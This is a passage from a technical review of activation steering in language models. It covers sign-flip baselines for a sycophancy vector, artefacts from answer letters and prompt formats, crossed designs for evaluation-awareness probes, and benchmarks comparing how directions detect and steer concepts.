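Luo and colleagues tested a vector against sycophancy, made by Contrastive Activation Addition (the many-pair difference of means), at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B. The effect of steering was the change in the gap between the model's scores for two possible answers, averaged over 128 items. They compared it with the effects of three families of directions, drawing 320 from each:

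- isotropic directions, which are equally likely to point anywhere;
- random combinations of the top eight principal components of the activations;
- sign-flipped directions, which average the same pair differences as the real vector but with random signs.

The steering vector had an effect of 4.23. The last two columns of the table give the cosines between the random directions and this vector.

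| Family | Effect at the 95th percentile | Draws that exceeded 4.23 | Adjusted p-value | Standard deviation of cosine | Share with cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 | .009 | 0.01 | 0% |
| Principal components | 3.84 | 0 | .009 | 0.34 | 8% |
| Sign-flipped | 4.12 | 4 | .016 | 0.58 | 25% |

The adjustment is Holm's, which multiplies the smallest of three p-values by 3, the next by 2 and the largest by 1, and doesn't let an adjusted value fall below the one before it. With no exceedances, the raw p-value is 1/321, and three times that is .009. With four exceedances, it is 5/321, or .016. Luo and colleagues had fixed a threshold of .01 in advance, so the average effect passed against two families and narrowly failed against the sign-flipped one. With two exceedances there instead of four, it would have passed against all three.

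They also required steering to do little harm on the items where it works worst. They compared the seventh-lowest of the 128 individual effects, which was −1.50 for the real vector. The adjusted p-values were .97, .87 and .79, so the real vector failed this tail test against every family. The p-value of .97 means that nearly all the isotropic directions did at least as well. The complete test requires both the average and the tail to pass against all three families, so the real vector failed it.

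A negative result could mean the test is too strict for any vector to pass. Luo and colleagues checked this in a later experiment with 512 items and 999 draws per family. A vector for continuing English text in French passed the complete test in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A vector for detoxification, which they expected to do less well, passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. A vector can therefore pass the complete test, at least when its effect is as obvious as a change of language.

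These three passes depend on each sign being exactly as likely to be positive as negative. None of them held in a sensitivity analysis with a parameter of 1.10, which in its standard form allows the odds of a pair's orientation to differ from even by up to 10%.

Luo and colleagues also tested how strong an effect has to be for the comparison of averages to detect it. They built artificial directions with a known cosine to the behaviour's gradient, the direction in which a small push changes the score fastest. Using a looser criterion (exceeding the 95th percentile of all three families), they detected directions with a cosine of 0.20 but not 0.15. The sycophancy vector had a cosine of 0.154, so its failure against the sign-flipped family is weak evidence that it is no better than chance. They did not calibrate the tail test this way, so the vector's failure on that test is even harder to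 interpret.

### Why sign-flipped directions can resemble the estimate

It is hard for the steering vector to have a larger effect than every sign-flipped vector because many of them point in nearly the same direction as it does. The four sign-flipped draws with larger effects than the steering vector had cosines of 0.93, 0.87, 0.86 and 0.80 with it. Random signs remove the concept on average, but any one set of signs leaves a little of the shared shift, and steering scales that remainder up again.

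Let $u$ be the estimate scaled to length 1 and $p_i = d_i \cdot u$ the part of pair $i$'s difference that lies along it. The component of the sign-flipped average along $u$ is

$$\frac1n\sum_i \epsilon_i p_i,$$

which averages zero and has a standard deviation of $\mathrm{rms}(p_i)/\sqrt n$, where rms is the root mean square. The length of the whole sign-flipped average is about $\mathrm{rms}(\|d_i\|)/\sqrt n$. The cosine is the component divided by the length, so $\sqrt n$ cancels and the standard deviation of the cosine is approximately

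$$A = \frac{\mathrm{rms}(p_i)}{\mathrm{rms}(\|d_i\|)}.$$

More pairs make the sign-flipped average shorter, but they shrink its component along $u$ in the same proportion, so its angle to the estimate is no more likely to be wide with 10,000 pairs than with 100. How wide the angle tends to be depends on how much of a typical pair difference lies along the estimate. In the Qwen experiment, $A$ was 0.61, close to the measured standard deviation of 0.58.

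If the noise is equally strong in every direction and there are many pairs, $A^2$ is about $1/(1+r)$. In the running example, this makes $A$ about 0.2, so sign-flipped directions would rarely have a cosine above 0.5 with the estimate. For $r = 1.7$, $A$ is 0.61. Matching pairs closely lowers $r$ and improves the estimate, but it also makes the estimate harder to distinguish from its sign-flipped versions. If every pair had exactly the same difference, each sign-flipped average would be a short vector pointing along the estimate or opposite to it. Rescaling would turn about half of these vectors into the estimate, so the p-value for steering would be about 0.5 even though the direction was measured perfectly.

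The test on length doesn't have this problem, because it uses the length that rescaling discards. In the extreme case, with 100 pairs, the sign-flipped averages would have only about a tenth of the true length, and the test would decisively reject equal means. $A$ can also be misleadingly high when the pairs vary strongly along $u$ without a consistent sign. The test on length helps to tell these cases apart.

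Luo and colleagues calculated $A$ for 21 combinations of dataset, model and layer, all from related Qwen models. It predicted the spread of the cosines well, with a correlation of 0.98 and an average error of 0.075. Across combinations, between 15% and 48% of sign-flipped directions had a cosine of at least 0.5. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting $A$ and the distribution of cosines whenever a study uses this baseline, since calculating $A$ needs only the stored activations.

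They also examined how the effect of the 960 random directions depended on their cosine with the steering vector. Directions with a cosine near zero had 29% of the vector's effect, so almost any vector of this size produces part of the effect. Directions with a cosine of 0.30 had 73% of the effect, those with 0.49 had 85%, and those with 0.90 had 97%. The average effect at 0.30 was larger than that of 95% of isotropic directions. In the running example, two or three pairs would give an estimate that good, so having a larger effect than isotropic directions is poor evidence that an estimate is accurate.

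This analysis came after the results were known, and it covers one behaviour at one layer of one model. The curve also pools three families that may differ in ways other than their cosines.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, compared similar baselines more widely, for seven behaviours in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. At 109 combinations of layer and strength, Raj drew 20 directions of each type and checked whether the real vector's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of their effects. Depending on the model, it did so in 91% to 100% of cases against random directions of equal length, 53% to 96% against sign-flipped directions, and 80% to 91% against random directions with matched KL divergence.

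The average effect of the sign-flipped directions was close to zero, but this average is misleading because such directions are as likely to point against the estimate as along it. Their effects cancel in the average even though many are large. Raj treats the percentages as descriptive because 20 draws are too few for a calibrated test. Even if no draw had a larger effect than the estimate, the p-value could not be lower than 1/21, or .048.

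### From a valid p-value to a claim about the concept

The p-value of .016 can be valid even though the sign-flipped directions are similar to the estimate. Its validity depends on exchangeability, the condition that flipping a pair's sign would not change the distribution of the data if the labels were irrelevant. But because some random relabellings produce near copies of the estimate, failing the test is not evidence that the vector is unrelated to sycophancy.

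A significant result in a sign-flip test shows only that the labels matter. In the pairs used to compute the sycophancy vector, the positive answer always begins with "No" and the negative answer with "Yes". Flipping a pair's sign reverses the word along with the concept, so a significant result would not show whether the word or the concept is responsible.

To claim that a direction represents a particular concept, a researcher has to test that claim against a rival explanation in a case where the two predict different results. For example, a vector meant to reduce sycophancy might just make the model contradict the user. Luo and colleagues tested this with 64 facts, each in one prompt where the user is wrong and another where the user is right. A vector for truthfulness should raise the score when the user is wrong and not lower it when the user is right. Across two models and two scoring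 methods, steering raised the score in all four combinations when the user was wrong, but in three of them it lowered the score by more than the permitted margin when the user was right. Those three results fit contradiction better than truthfulness, and testing only prompts where the user is wrong would not have revealed this.

The fourth case, Qwen with scores for complete answer choices, passed both parts. But when human raters judged freely written answers, steering Qwen raised the share of correct answers to mistaken users by only 2 percentage points, not a significant change. Steering DeepSeek, which had failed with both kinds of score, raised that share by 17 points without a significant loss of correct answers when the user was right. So a conclusion about specificity holds only for the kind of output the researcher tested.

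One can also scramble the labels to estimate how much of an effect depends on them. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a sentence in which an expert endorses a wrong option, and looked for a direction that encodes which option the expert named. In one model, intervening on this direction changed the model's later explanation of its answer more than intervening on a random direction with matched geometry, in all three repetitions. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Only the remaining 24% to 39% was attributable to which option the expert named, and a comparison with the random direction alone would not have shown this.

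Such percentages are easier to interpret alongside the cosine between the two directions. If a scrambled direction is nearly perpendicular to the original, the effect it reproduces is not specific to the original direction, but if the two point the same way, scrambling has not removed the signal. Eftekharizadeh also recommends measuring how far each intervention moves the activations. For instance, removing the component along a direction changes an activation only as much as the activation varies along that direction, so two vectors of length 1 can produce edits of very different sizes.

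## Does the direction represent the concept or the prompts?

A direction can be repeatable and statistically significant even when much of its orientation comes from how the researcher wrote the prompts. To detect such an artefact, researchers have to change the prompts so that the concept and the suspected artefact no longer occur together.

### Why averaging leaves the artefact in place

Suppose the two texts in every pair differ in the concept, which shifts the activation by $v$, and in some other feature of the prompt, which shifts it by $b$. Averaging the differences over many pairs removes the noise and leaves $v + b$. If $v$ and $b$ are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between the estimated direction and $v$ approaches $1/\sqrt 2 \approx 0.71$, rather than 1, as the researcher collects more pairs.

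Reversing the artefact in half of the pairs removes it, as in the earlier answer-letter example. If a share $p$ of the pairs has it one way round, $(2p-1)b$ remains, and the cosine tends to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (2p-1)^2\rho^2}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\|b\|}{\|v\|}.$$

When the artefact and the concept difference are equally long, an 80/20 split gives a cosine of 0.86 and a 60/40 split gives 0.98. Rough balance is therefore enough when the artefact is no longer than the concept difference. If the artefact is five times as long, a 60/40 split gives a cosine of only 0.71.

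### Answer letters and the effect of steering

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found early evidence that balance might not be enough. They computed difference-of-means vectors for 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions in a Llama model and a Qwen model. In each dataset, they randomised whether A or B was the answer that shows the behaviour and, where the answers were "Yes" and "No", whether "Yes" or "No" was. They then measured how strongly steering moved the model towards that answer on each question. In several datasets, steering moved the model away from it on almost half of the questions.

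How well steering worked often depended on which letter or word stood for the behaviour. Steering worked better when the letter was B in a corrigibility dataset and when it was A in a self-awareness dataset. "Yes" was generally easier to steer towards than "No". The choice of letter and the choice of word explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets and little in others.

Tan and colleagues suspect that the vectors encode such factors instead of the behaviour. A preference for one letter may have another cause. If each letter marks the behaviour equally often in the prompts, a constant difference between the letters cancels from the average, but a vector with no letter component can still favour one letter after later layers process it. For example, if steering raises the behaviour's answer over the alternative by 1 and also raises A over B by 1.5, whatever A stands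 for, the total effect is 2.5 when A shows the behaviour and −0.5 when B does. Averaging the two cases would hide this difference, so researchers should report the effect for each letter separately.

### One behaviour, seven prompt types

Braun and colleagues changed much more of the prompt, comparing seven prompt types that combine up to three elements: an answer letter already filled in, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. Vectors for the same behaviour from two different prompt types had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86.

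Sampling noise explains little of this difference. Each vector was computed from 250 pairs, and vectors from the same prompt type had a cosine similarity above 0.99 when each came from 200 to 500 pairs. The position of the activation probably matters more. In prompts without a filled-in answer letter, the activation comes from the point where the model is about to choose an answer, while in prompts with one it comes from the answer itself, where the model is already preparing the next token.

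If each vector is the sum of the same concept shift and its own artefact, and the artefacts are equally long and perpendicular to the shift and to each other, then two vectors with a cosine of $c$ between them each have a cosine of $\sqrt c$ with the concept. A cosine of 0.86 between the vectors would then imply 0.93 with the concept, and 0.07 would imply only 0.26.

Yet the vectors steered about equally well, and datasets that were easy to steer with one prompt type were usually easy with the others. We would expect this if all the vectors contain the concept at full length and the artefacts hardly affect the answers. Braun's explanation is instead that the behaviour does not correspond to a single direction, and each prompt type yields a different linear approximation of it. If so, there is no artefact-free direction to find. Both explanations are uncertain because Braun tested all seven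 vectors on the same question format, which may favour vectors made from similar prompts and can't show which vectors would work elsewhere.

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) varied the format of the prompts used to compute function vectors. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the few attention heads that most affect how a model continues a series of worked examples. Attention heads are components that move information between token positions. For the same relation, such as "opposite of", the vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice examples were nearly perpendicular. When Llama 3.1 70B was given "salty", the open-ended vector raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points, whereas the multiple-choice vector raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points.

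A function vector is an average with nothing subtracted, so it keeps everything the prompt format contributes. Subtracting the function vector for another relation in the same format would remove much of that contribution.

### Reassigning the letters under a fixed direction

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more direct test that keeps the direction fixed and changes only what the answer letters mean.

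Gao and colleagues' main dataset, NormBank, labels behaviours as taboo, normal or expected in a given context. For example, cooking food on a boat is expected of the chef but taboo for the engineer. Each prompt describes a situation, lists the options A (taboo), B (normal) and C (expected), and ends just before the answer. They subtracted the mean activation for taboo situations from the mean for expected ones to get a direction from taboo to expected, and computed directions from taboo to normal and from normal to expected in the same way.

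Both texts in a pair list the same options, so they contain the same letters. The activations can still encode different letters, because the model is often about to answer A after one text and C after the other. Matching the texts more closely would not remove this artefact.

Now let A mean expected, B mean taboo and C mean normal. Adding the taboo-to-expected direction should raise A relative to B if the direction represents the meaning, but raise C relative to A, as it did with the original letter assignments, if it represents the letters. The table gives both effects as changes in log-probability, averaged over the three directions and four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, after subtracting the effect of random directions of the same length.

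| Meaning of A, B and C | Effect on the original letters | Effect on the original meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The effect followed the letters more than the meanings under all five reassignments.

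These figures also allow a rough estimate of how much of the original effect came from each source. Over all six assignments, every letter has every meaning equally often, so a pure push on the letters has an average effect of zero on the meanings. Under the original assignment it has its full effect, so the other five must average minus one fifth of that. The same holds for the effect of a pure push on the meanings on the letters. If the direction combines a letter push $L$ with a meaning push $M$, the averages over the five reassignments are

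$$L - \tfrac15 M = 3.39, \qquad M - \tfrac15 L = 0.29.$$

This gives 3.59 for $L$ and 1.01 for $M$. Their sum is 4.60, close to the 4.63 that Gao and colleagues measured with the original letters. By this estimate, about a fifth of the original effect came from the meaning. The estimate holds only on average, and single reassignments differ from it by 1 or more.

In this test, each letter always appears on the same line of the option list, so the direction might represent the line instead of the letter. Gao and colleagues therefore combined the six assignments with three sets of identifiers (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3) and six line orders, which makes 108 conditions. They left out combinations of assignment and identifier set for which the unsteered model couldn't reliably match each identifier to its meaning. In the next table, C, Z and 3 count as the same identifier.

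| Model | Identifier | Meaning | Line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.55 | 2.20 | 1.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.02 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.35 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

The identifier mattered more than the line in every model, but in Qwen the meaning mattered most. New identifiers weakened the effect. In Mistral it fell from 4.68 with A/B/C to 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with digits, so a large part of it depends on the specific letters A, B and C.

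Gao and colleagues located the letter effect within the steering vector by finding the 4 to 16 directions in each model along which a small push most changes the preference among A, B and C. The part of the vector that lies in these directions accounts for 15.4% of the vector's squared length but kept 96.3% of the letter effect, while the rest kept 1.0%.

Part of this result follows from how they chose the directions. Steering outside those directions can barely change the letters' scores, whatever it represents, so the rest of the vector may still contain the concept in a form this test can't detect. Projecting out the letter component still wouldn't fix the vector for this task, because the rest hardly changed the answers.

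Two other datasets gave different results. On MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the letters mattered more than the meaning on average under all five reassignments, but in Qwen the meaning mattered more under all five. On Social Chemistry 101, where the model rates actions as bad, ok or good, the meaning mattered more on average under every reassignment.

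The choice of layer may explain some of this. For NormBank, Gao and colleagues used a layer about three quarters of the way through each model, but for Social Chemistry they used earlier layers in three of the four models. When they computed the NormBank directions halfway through the models, the meaning had a larger effect than the letters on that dataset too (0.13 against 0.07 in the probabilities of the options).

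### When correct answers are also the probable ones

The choice of questions can also create an artefact. A capable model usually assigns higher probability to correct answers than to wrong ones, so a direction computed from correct and wrong answers may reflect the probability the model assigns to an answer. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* proposes that this effect explains directions for correctness, social bias and safety in question answering. An answer basin is the set of all continuations that lead to the same answer, and its mass is their total probability.

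The paper's main test fits two linear probes to the same labels, correct and wrong, but on different questions. The aligned probe uses questions where the model gives the correct answer more probability than the wrong one, and the conflict probe uses questions where it gives the wrong answer more. In all 12 combinations of four models and three datasets, the aligned probe beat a baseline that picks the answer whose words have the highest average log-probability, while the conflict probe did worse than that baseline.

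Correctness labels were unnecessary. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, probes fitted only to pairs of wrong answers, with the more probable one as the positive example, chose the correct answer to 78% of science questions, compared with 50% for the baseline.

A steering vector from the paper, computed in a small Gemma model, behaved similarly. It was the mean activation on correct answers minus the mean on wrong ones. When added to the model's activations on new questions, it favoured whichever answer the model already gave a higher probability, correct or not.

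This reversal was observed in one model and two datasets, with a vector computed only from questions where the correct answer was the more probable one. Because correctness and probability always occurred together in those questions, the experiment can't show how a vector from balanced data would behave. The reversal could also occur with a direction for what the model represents as correct, if the model gives a wrong answer more probability because it represents that answer as correct.

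Probability does not fully explain the results, either. When a small Qwen model wrote out its reasoning on school maths problems, the conflict probe still picked a correct solution for 71% of questions, compared with 79% for the aligned probe. A probe that had only learned to prefer improbable answers would probably have done much worse. Most of the other experiments use fixed lists of answers, because it is harder to estimate the total probability of an answer that the model can phrase in many ways.

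### Counterbalancing the artefact or crossing it with the concept

Gao and colleagues tested counterbalancing on their own directions. They computed one direction under each of the six letter assignments, averaged the six and rescaled the result to the original length. Across the 108 conditions, the identifier effect of the original directions exceeded the meaning effect by 0.58 on average. With the balanced directions, the meaning effect was larger by 0.96. Mistral was the only model in which the identifier effect remained slightly larger.

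Before rescaling, the average of the six vectors was about 75% as long as they were. For vectors of equal length, this ratio equals their mean cosine with the average, so the single-assignment vectors had a mean cosine of about 0.75 with the balanced one. The cosine of 0.71 in the opening example is therefore realistic.

With the original letters, the balanced direction had a smaller effect than the unbalanced one (1.26 against 4.62). When the model had to answer with the words "taboo", "normal" and "expected", the balanced direction had the larger effect (3.91 against 2.85). Testing only with the original letters would have made the unbalanced direction look better, even though it contains the artefact.

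Some artefacts, such as the format of a whole prompt, can't be reversed within a pair. A researcher can instead cross the concept with the format by collecting texts with and without the concept in both formats. Writing $\bar a_{+,1}$ for the mean activation with the concept in format 1, and so on, the direction is

$$\hat d = \tfrac12\big[(\bar a_{+,1} - \bar a_{-,1}) + (\bar a_{+,2} - \bar a_{-,2})\big].$$

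Anything a format adds to all of its texts cancels within each bracket. If the cosine between the brackets is near zero even with plenty of data, the concept has no common direction in the two formats, and the average describes neither well.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used a crossed design to study how models distinguish tests from real use. Researchers often fit a probe to separate benchmark questions from user chats, so a prompt's purpose and format vary together. Devbunova added user requests rewritten as benchmark questions, and casual-looking evaluation prompts taken from the opening lines of dialogues in a test dataset.

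In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the usual probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten user requests and none of the dialogue lines as tests. Rewriting requests in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the template, not to formal language. A probe fitted to all four groups classified 7.2% of the rewritten requests and 100% of the dialogue lines as tests.

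*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes this as recovering a genuine signal of context, which overstates the evidence. All the real-use prompts came from one collection of chats, and the test examples came from the same four groups as the training examples, so the probe could have succeeded by recognising typical chat topics. The opening line of a dialogue is also a doubtful example of an evaluation, as Devbunova acknowledges. Crossing removed the format artefact, but the source of the texts was still correlated with the label.

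### Extracting before the answer options

Another remedy is to take the activation before the artefact can affect it. Gao and colleagues recomputed their directions from activations at the end of the situation description, before the question and the options. The letter effect, measured in option probabilities, fell by 98.3%, from 0.218 to 0.004.

The effect on the meanings also fell, from 0.017 to 0.007, and lengthening the new vector to match the old one did not restore it. The direction taken before the question did not contain the letters, but it had almost no effect in this test. One possible reason is that the model does not classify the behaviour until the question makes this necessary. Placing the question before the situation and the options after the situation would test this.

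### Testing on unseen formats

Researchers often test a direction on new datasets, but this helps only if the artefact no longer varies with the concept in the new data. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic. The prompts in each pair differ only in whether their wording suggests a test or real use. The paper tests the resulting direction on four other datasets, which include real chats and benchmark maths problems. These differ in format as well as purpose, so a direction that detected only format could separate them.

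Changing the answer format is a more demanding test. Gao and colleagues took published steering vectors for hallucination and refusal in two Llama 2 models and swapped the answer letters A and B. The vectors then had 94% to 110% of their original effect. When the models wrote free answers, the hallucination vector raised ratings of hallucination by 1.6 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but the refusal vector did not raise ratings of refusal.

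Researchers can also use several formats to choose which parts of the model to read. Opiełka and colleagues selected attention heads whose outputs were similar for the same relation across formats and languages. Vectors from these heads made "sweet" more likely after "salty" by 49 percentage points when computed from open-ended English examples, 54 from open-ended French and 35 from multiple-choice. But these vectors generally steered less strongly than function vectors when the format stayed the same.

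### Changing only the meaning

The tests so far change the form of a prompt and keep its meaning. Sofroniew and colleagues did the reverse with their emotion vectors. In one template, a user says they took some number of milligrams of Tylenol for back pain. The researchers varied only the number, from a safe dose to a dangerous one, and measured the activation just before the assistant's reply. Activations along the emotion vectors changed with the dose.

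A vector that responded only to topic, style or emotional words could not produce this result. A vector that responded to large numbers as such still could, so the check works best alongside templates in which a larger number is good news. The check also can't rule out that the vector contains something besides the emotion.

### A direction with an artefact may still contain the concept

A direction that contains an artefact may still contain the concept. In the opening example, the estimate $v + b$ contains the whole concept shift, so steering with it moves the activations as far along $v$ as a perfect estimate would. If $b$ has little influence on the outputs that matter, the estimate may work well enough in practice.

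There is some evidence that the original NormBank directions represent the concept. They raised the right answer even when the prompt had no letter options and the model had to reply "taboo", "normal" or "expected". This is not decisive, because a direction computed from prompts that contained only the label words, without any situation, raised those words almost as much (2.62, against 2.85 for the original directions). A better test used invented words, such as "dax" for taboo and "wug" for expected. The original directions had a positive effect in all 12 combinations of model and contrast, while the direction from label words had little effect. However, the prompt defined the invented words in the same order as the original options, so the order may have contributed.

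Even an artefact that does no harm in steering can mislead a researcher who compares directions. For example, two unrelated concepts might have perpendicular shifts of equal length. If the researcher estimates both with the same flawed template, and its artefact has that same length and is perpendicular to both shifts, the two estimates will have a cosine of 0.5 instead of 0.

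## Do cleaner directions detect and steer better?

Nobody knows the true direction of a concept in a real model, so researchers can't directly measure how much error a correction removes. As proxies, they measure how well the direction detects the concept in new texts, how strongly it steers the model, how much it disturbs unrelated output, and how similar the directions from different datasets are. A correction can improve one of these and worsen another.

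### What the measures respond to

For a direction $v$ of length 1, three of the proxies depend on different quantities:

$$\text{detection: } \frac{v \cdot \mu}{\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma v}}, \qquad \text{steering: } g \cdot v, \qquad \text{side effects: } v^\top F v.$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance, $g$ is the gradient of the behaviour's score with respect to the activation, and $F$ is the sensitivity matrix from the KL formula. The quantities $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ describe activations on the chosen texts, while $g$ and $F$ describe what later layers do with an activation, so the three measures can disagree. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the discriminant direction detected the concept better than the difference of means. But if $g = (1, 1.5)$, moving the activation a distance of 1 along the discriminant direction lowers the behaviour's score by 0.27, while moving it the same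 distance along the difference of means raises the score by 1.

The measures also change little with sampling noise. The table uses the running example ($r = 25$) and assumes that the classes are 3 standard deviations apart along $\mu$, that scores vary equally along all the estimates, that the noise doesn't affect the behaviour, and that the model is equally sensitive in every direction.

| Pairs | Cosine with $\mu$ | Detection | Steering effect at equal length | Side effects at equal steering effect |
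|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.71 | 0.933 | 71% | 2.00 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.971 | 89% | 1.25 |
| 400 | 0.97 | 0.980 | 97% | 1.06 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.983 | 100% | 1.00 |

With 100 pairs, a correction that removed all the noise would raise the detection score by only 0.012. It would also make the vector steer more strongly, but raising the noisy vector's coefficient by 12% would have the same effect. The remaining benefit is a 20% reduction in side effects. Real noise tends to lie in directions where activations vary most, so it probably reduces detection more than the table shows.

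### Detection and steering on 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared many kinds of direction at two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The 500 concepts came from the labels of sparse autoencoder latents. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 positive examples, which were answers to instructions that included the concept. The 72 negative examples were Gemma's answers to other instructions.

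The detection test used about 72 new texts per concept, some of which contained a related word in a different sense. For the steering test, Gemma answered 10 instructions at each of 14 strengths. A language model gave every answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether the concept was present, whether the answer followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero. Wu and colleagues used five of the instructions to choose the strength and reported the score on the other five.

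| Method | Detection (chance is 0.5) | Steering (maximum is 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Logistic probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Autoencoder latent chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Autoencoder latent chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The difference of means and the logistic probe detected concepts equally well, but the difference of means steered more than twice as well. Choosing the latent by its detection score on the training texts greatly improved detection and slightly worsened steering. Across the eight kinds of direction tested on both tasks, the rank correlation between average detection and steering scores was only 0.29. Detection scores are also a poor guide to the best layer for steering. Between layers 20 and 31 of the larger model, the detection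 score of the difference of means fell from 0.955 to 0.921, while its steering score fell from 0.322 to 0.158.

ReFT-r1 learns a direction that detects the concept and, when added to the activations, makes texts about it more probable. It steered more than twice as well as the difference of means using the same examples, so sampling noise is probably not the main limit on the difference of means here.

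The two sets of texts also have different authors, so every difference of means includes whatever distinguishes GPT-4o-mini's writing from Gemma's. This artefact helps with detection except on the texts with a related word, which GPT-4o-mini also wrote. All 500 concepts share the artefact, so subtracting the average of their vectors would remove much of it, as in the emotion study. Even a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914 on detection, so a high score on this test requires little knowledge of how the model represents the concept.

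### Later results for autoencoders

Several later papers improve the autoencoder scores by choosing latents differently. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) selects latents by an output score, which measures their effect on what the model writes, and reports a steering score almost three times the one in AxBench. Some of this gain does not come from the selection, because a rerun without it also scored higher than AxBench's result. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) selects latents by the change in the model's confidence in its next token, and raises the average steering score in three models.

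*From Input to Output* (2026) reports less favourable results for the output score. It compares filters by their average steering score on the 500 concepts in Gemma 2 2B, varying how many concepts each filter keeps. Its own filter, in which a language model judges descriptions of each latent, did 23.2% better than no filter and 30.5% better than the output score. These figures imply that the output score did about 6% worse than no filter. A filter that discards difficult concepts raises the average without improving any direction, so other methods should be scored on the same remaining concepts.

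Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched latents in Gemma 2 9B to the tags users give their Stack Exchange posts. After filtering by output score, they kept the 50 best matches. These latents steered nearly as well as LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to the model's weights, but not as well as prompting. However, the LoRA score comes from the original benchmark's concepts, while the autoencoder score comes from tags kept because they had a well-matched latent. The result shows that some latents steer well, but not that an autoencoder would beat the difference of means on a concept chosen in advance.

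### Two predictors of steering success

Braun looked for properties of the training activations that predict how well a difference of means will steer. One is agreement, the average cosine similarity between the individual pair differences and their mean. The other is separation, the distance between the two class means along that direction, in units of the within-class standard deviation. Across the 36 Llama 2 datasets, both had significant rank correlations with the size of the steering effect and with the share of questions on which steering backfired, which ranged from 3% to 50%.

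Bhattarai and Alhanai found similar correlations in six newer models and 38 datasets. Depending on the model, steering success correlated with agreement at 0.63 to 0.82 and with their signal-to-noise ratio, which measures separation over all dimensions, at 0.69 to 0.82. After they removed average differences between datasets, the correlations across all models remained at 0.65 and 0.74. Both predictors may therefore help researchers choose a layer as well as recognise a difficult dataset.

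Vector length may explain part of the correlation. Both studies measure steering success by how much the behaviour's score rises per unit of the coefficient, so a longer vector has an advantage. In Braun's data, pair differences have similar lengths across datasets, but they cancel more when they disagree, which shortens the mean. A typical pair difference was about twice as long as the mean in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. At the same coefficient, vectors from the most steerable datasets therefore shift the activations about twice as far as those from the least steerable. The share of questions on which steering backfires is better evidence, because it depends less on the size of the shift.

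### Low agreement from noise or from several directions

We can also use those length ratios to estimate how noisy the vectors are. The expected squared length of a pair difference is $(1+r)\|\mu\|^2$, so a ratio of 2 implies an $r$ of about 3, and a ratio of 4 implies about 15. With Braun's 250 pairs and an $r$ of 15, the estimated vector has a cosine of 0.97 with the limiting direction. Even a ratio of 6 would give 0.94. Sampling noise is therefore unlikely to be the main reason that steering works badly on the difficult datasets, and denoising would barely change their vectors.

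Pair differences can agree poorly with their average because they are noisy or because the pairs shift in different directions. Suppose every difference is the same shift plus perpendicular noise of equal length. Each difference then has a cosine of 0.71 with the shift, but the average of 100 pairs has a cosine of 0.995. If instead half the pairs shift along one direction and half along a perpendicular one, without any noise, each difference also has a cosine of 0.71 with the average. But the average stays 45 degrees from both shifts no matter how many pairs the researcher collects. Denoising therefore helps only when the cause is noise and the sample is small.

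Comparing random halves of the data can't distinguish these cases, because each half contains both kinds of pair. A researcher can instead compute one direction for each topic or type of question. If these directions agree less than directions computed from random groups of the same size, a single average combines several shifts.

Concepts with many values, such as animals and countries, may need more than one direction. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared single directions with affine subspaces, which have several dimensions and an offset from zero, for six such concepts in four models. The affine subspaces steered more reliably, but much of the advantage came from the offset, the mean activation for the concept, rather than the choice of dimensions. This may be because the steering procedure replaces part of each activation with a point from the subspace, so without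 an offset it also shrinks the large component that all activations share. The result is therefore weak evidence that these concepts need several directions when steering only adds a vector.

### Good detectors that push the wrong way

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about 50 invented entities, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two groups perfectly, even on questions it wasn't trained on. The difference of means also had a perfect detection score, but adding it to the model's activations made the model refuse less often and fabricate more answers. The difference of means was nearly orthogonal to a direction that promotes refusal words, with a cosine similarity of −0.06.

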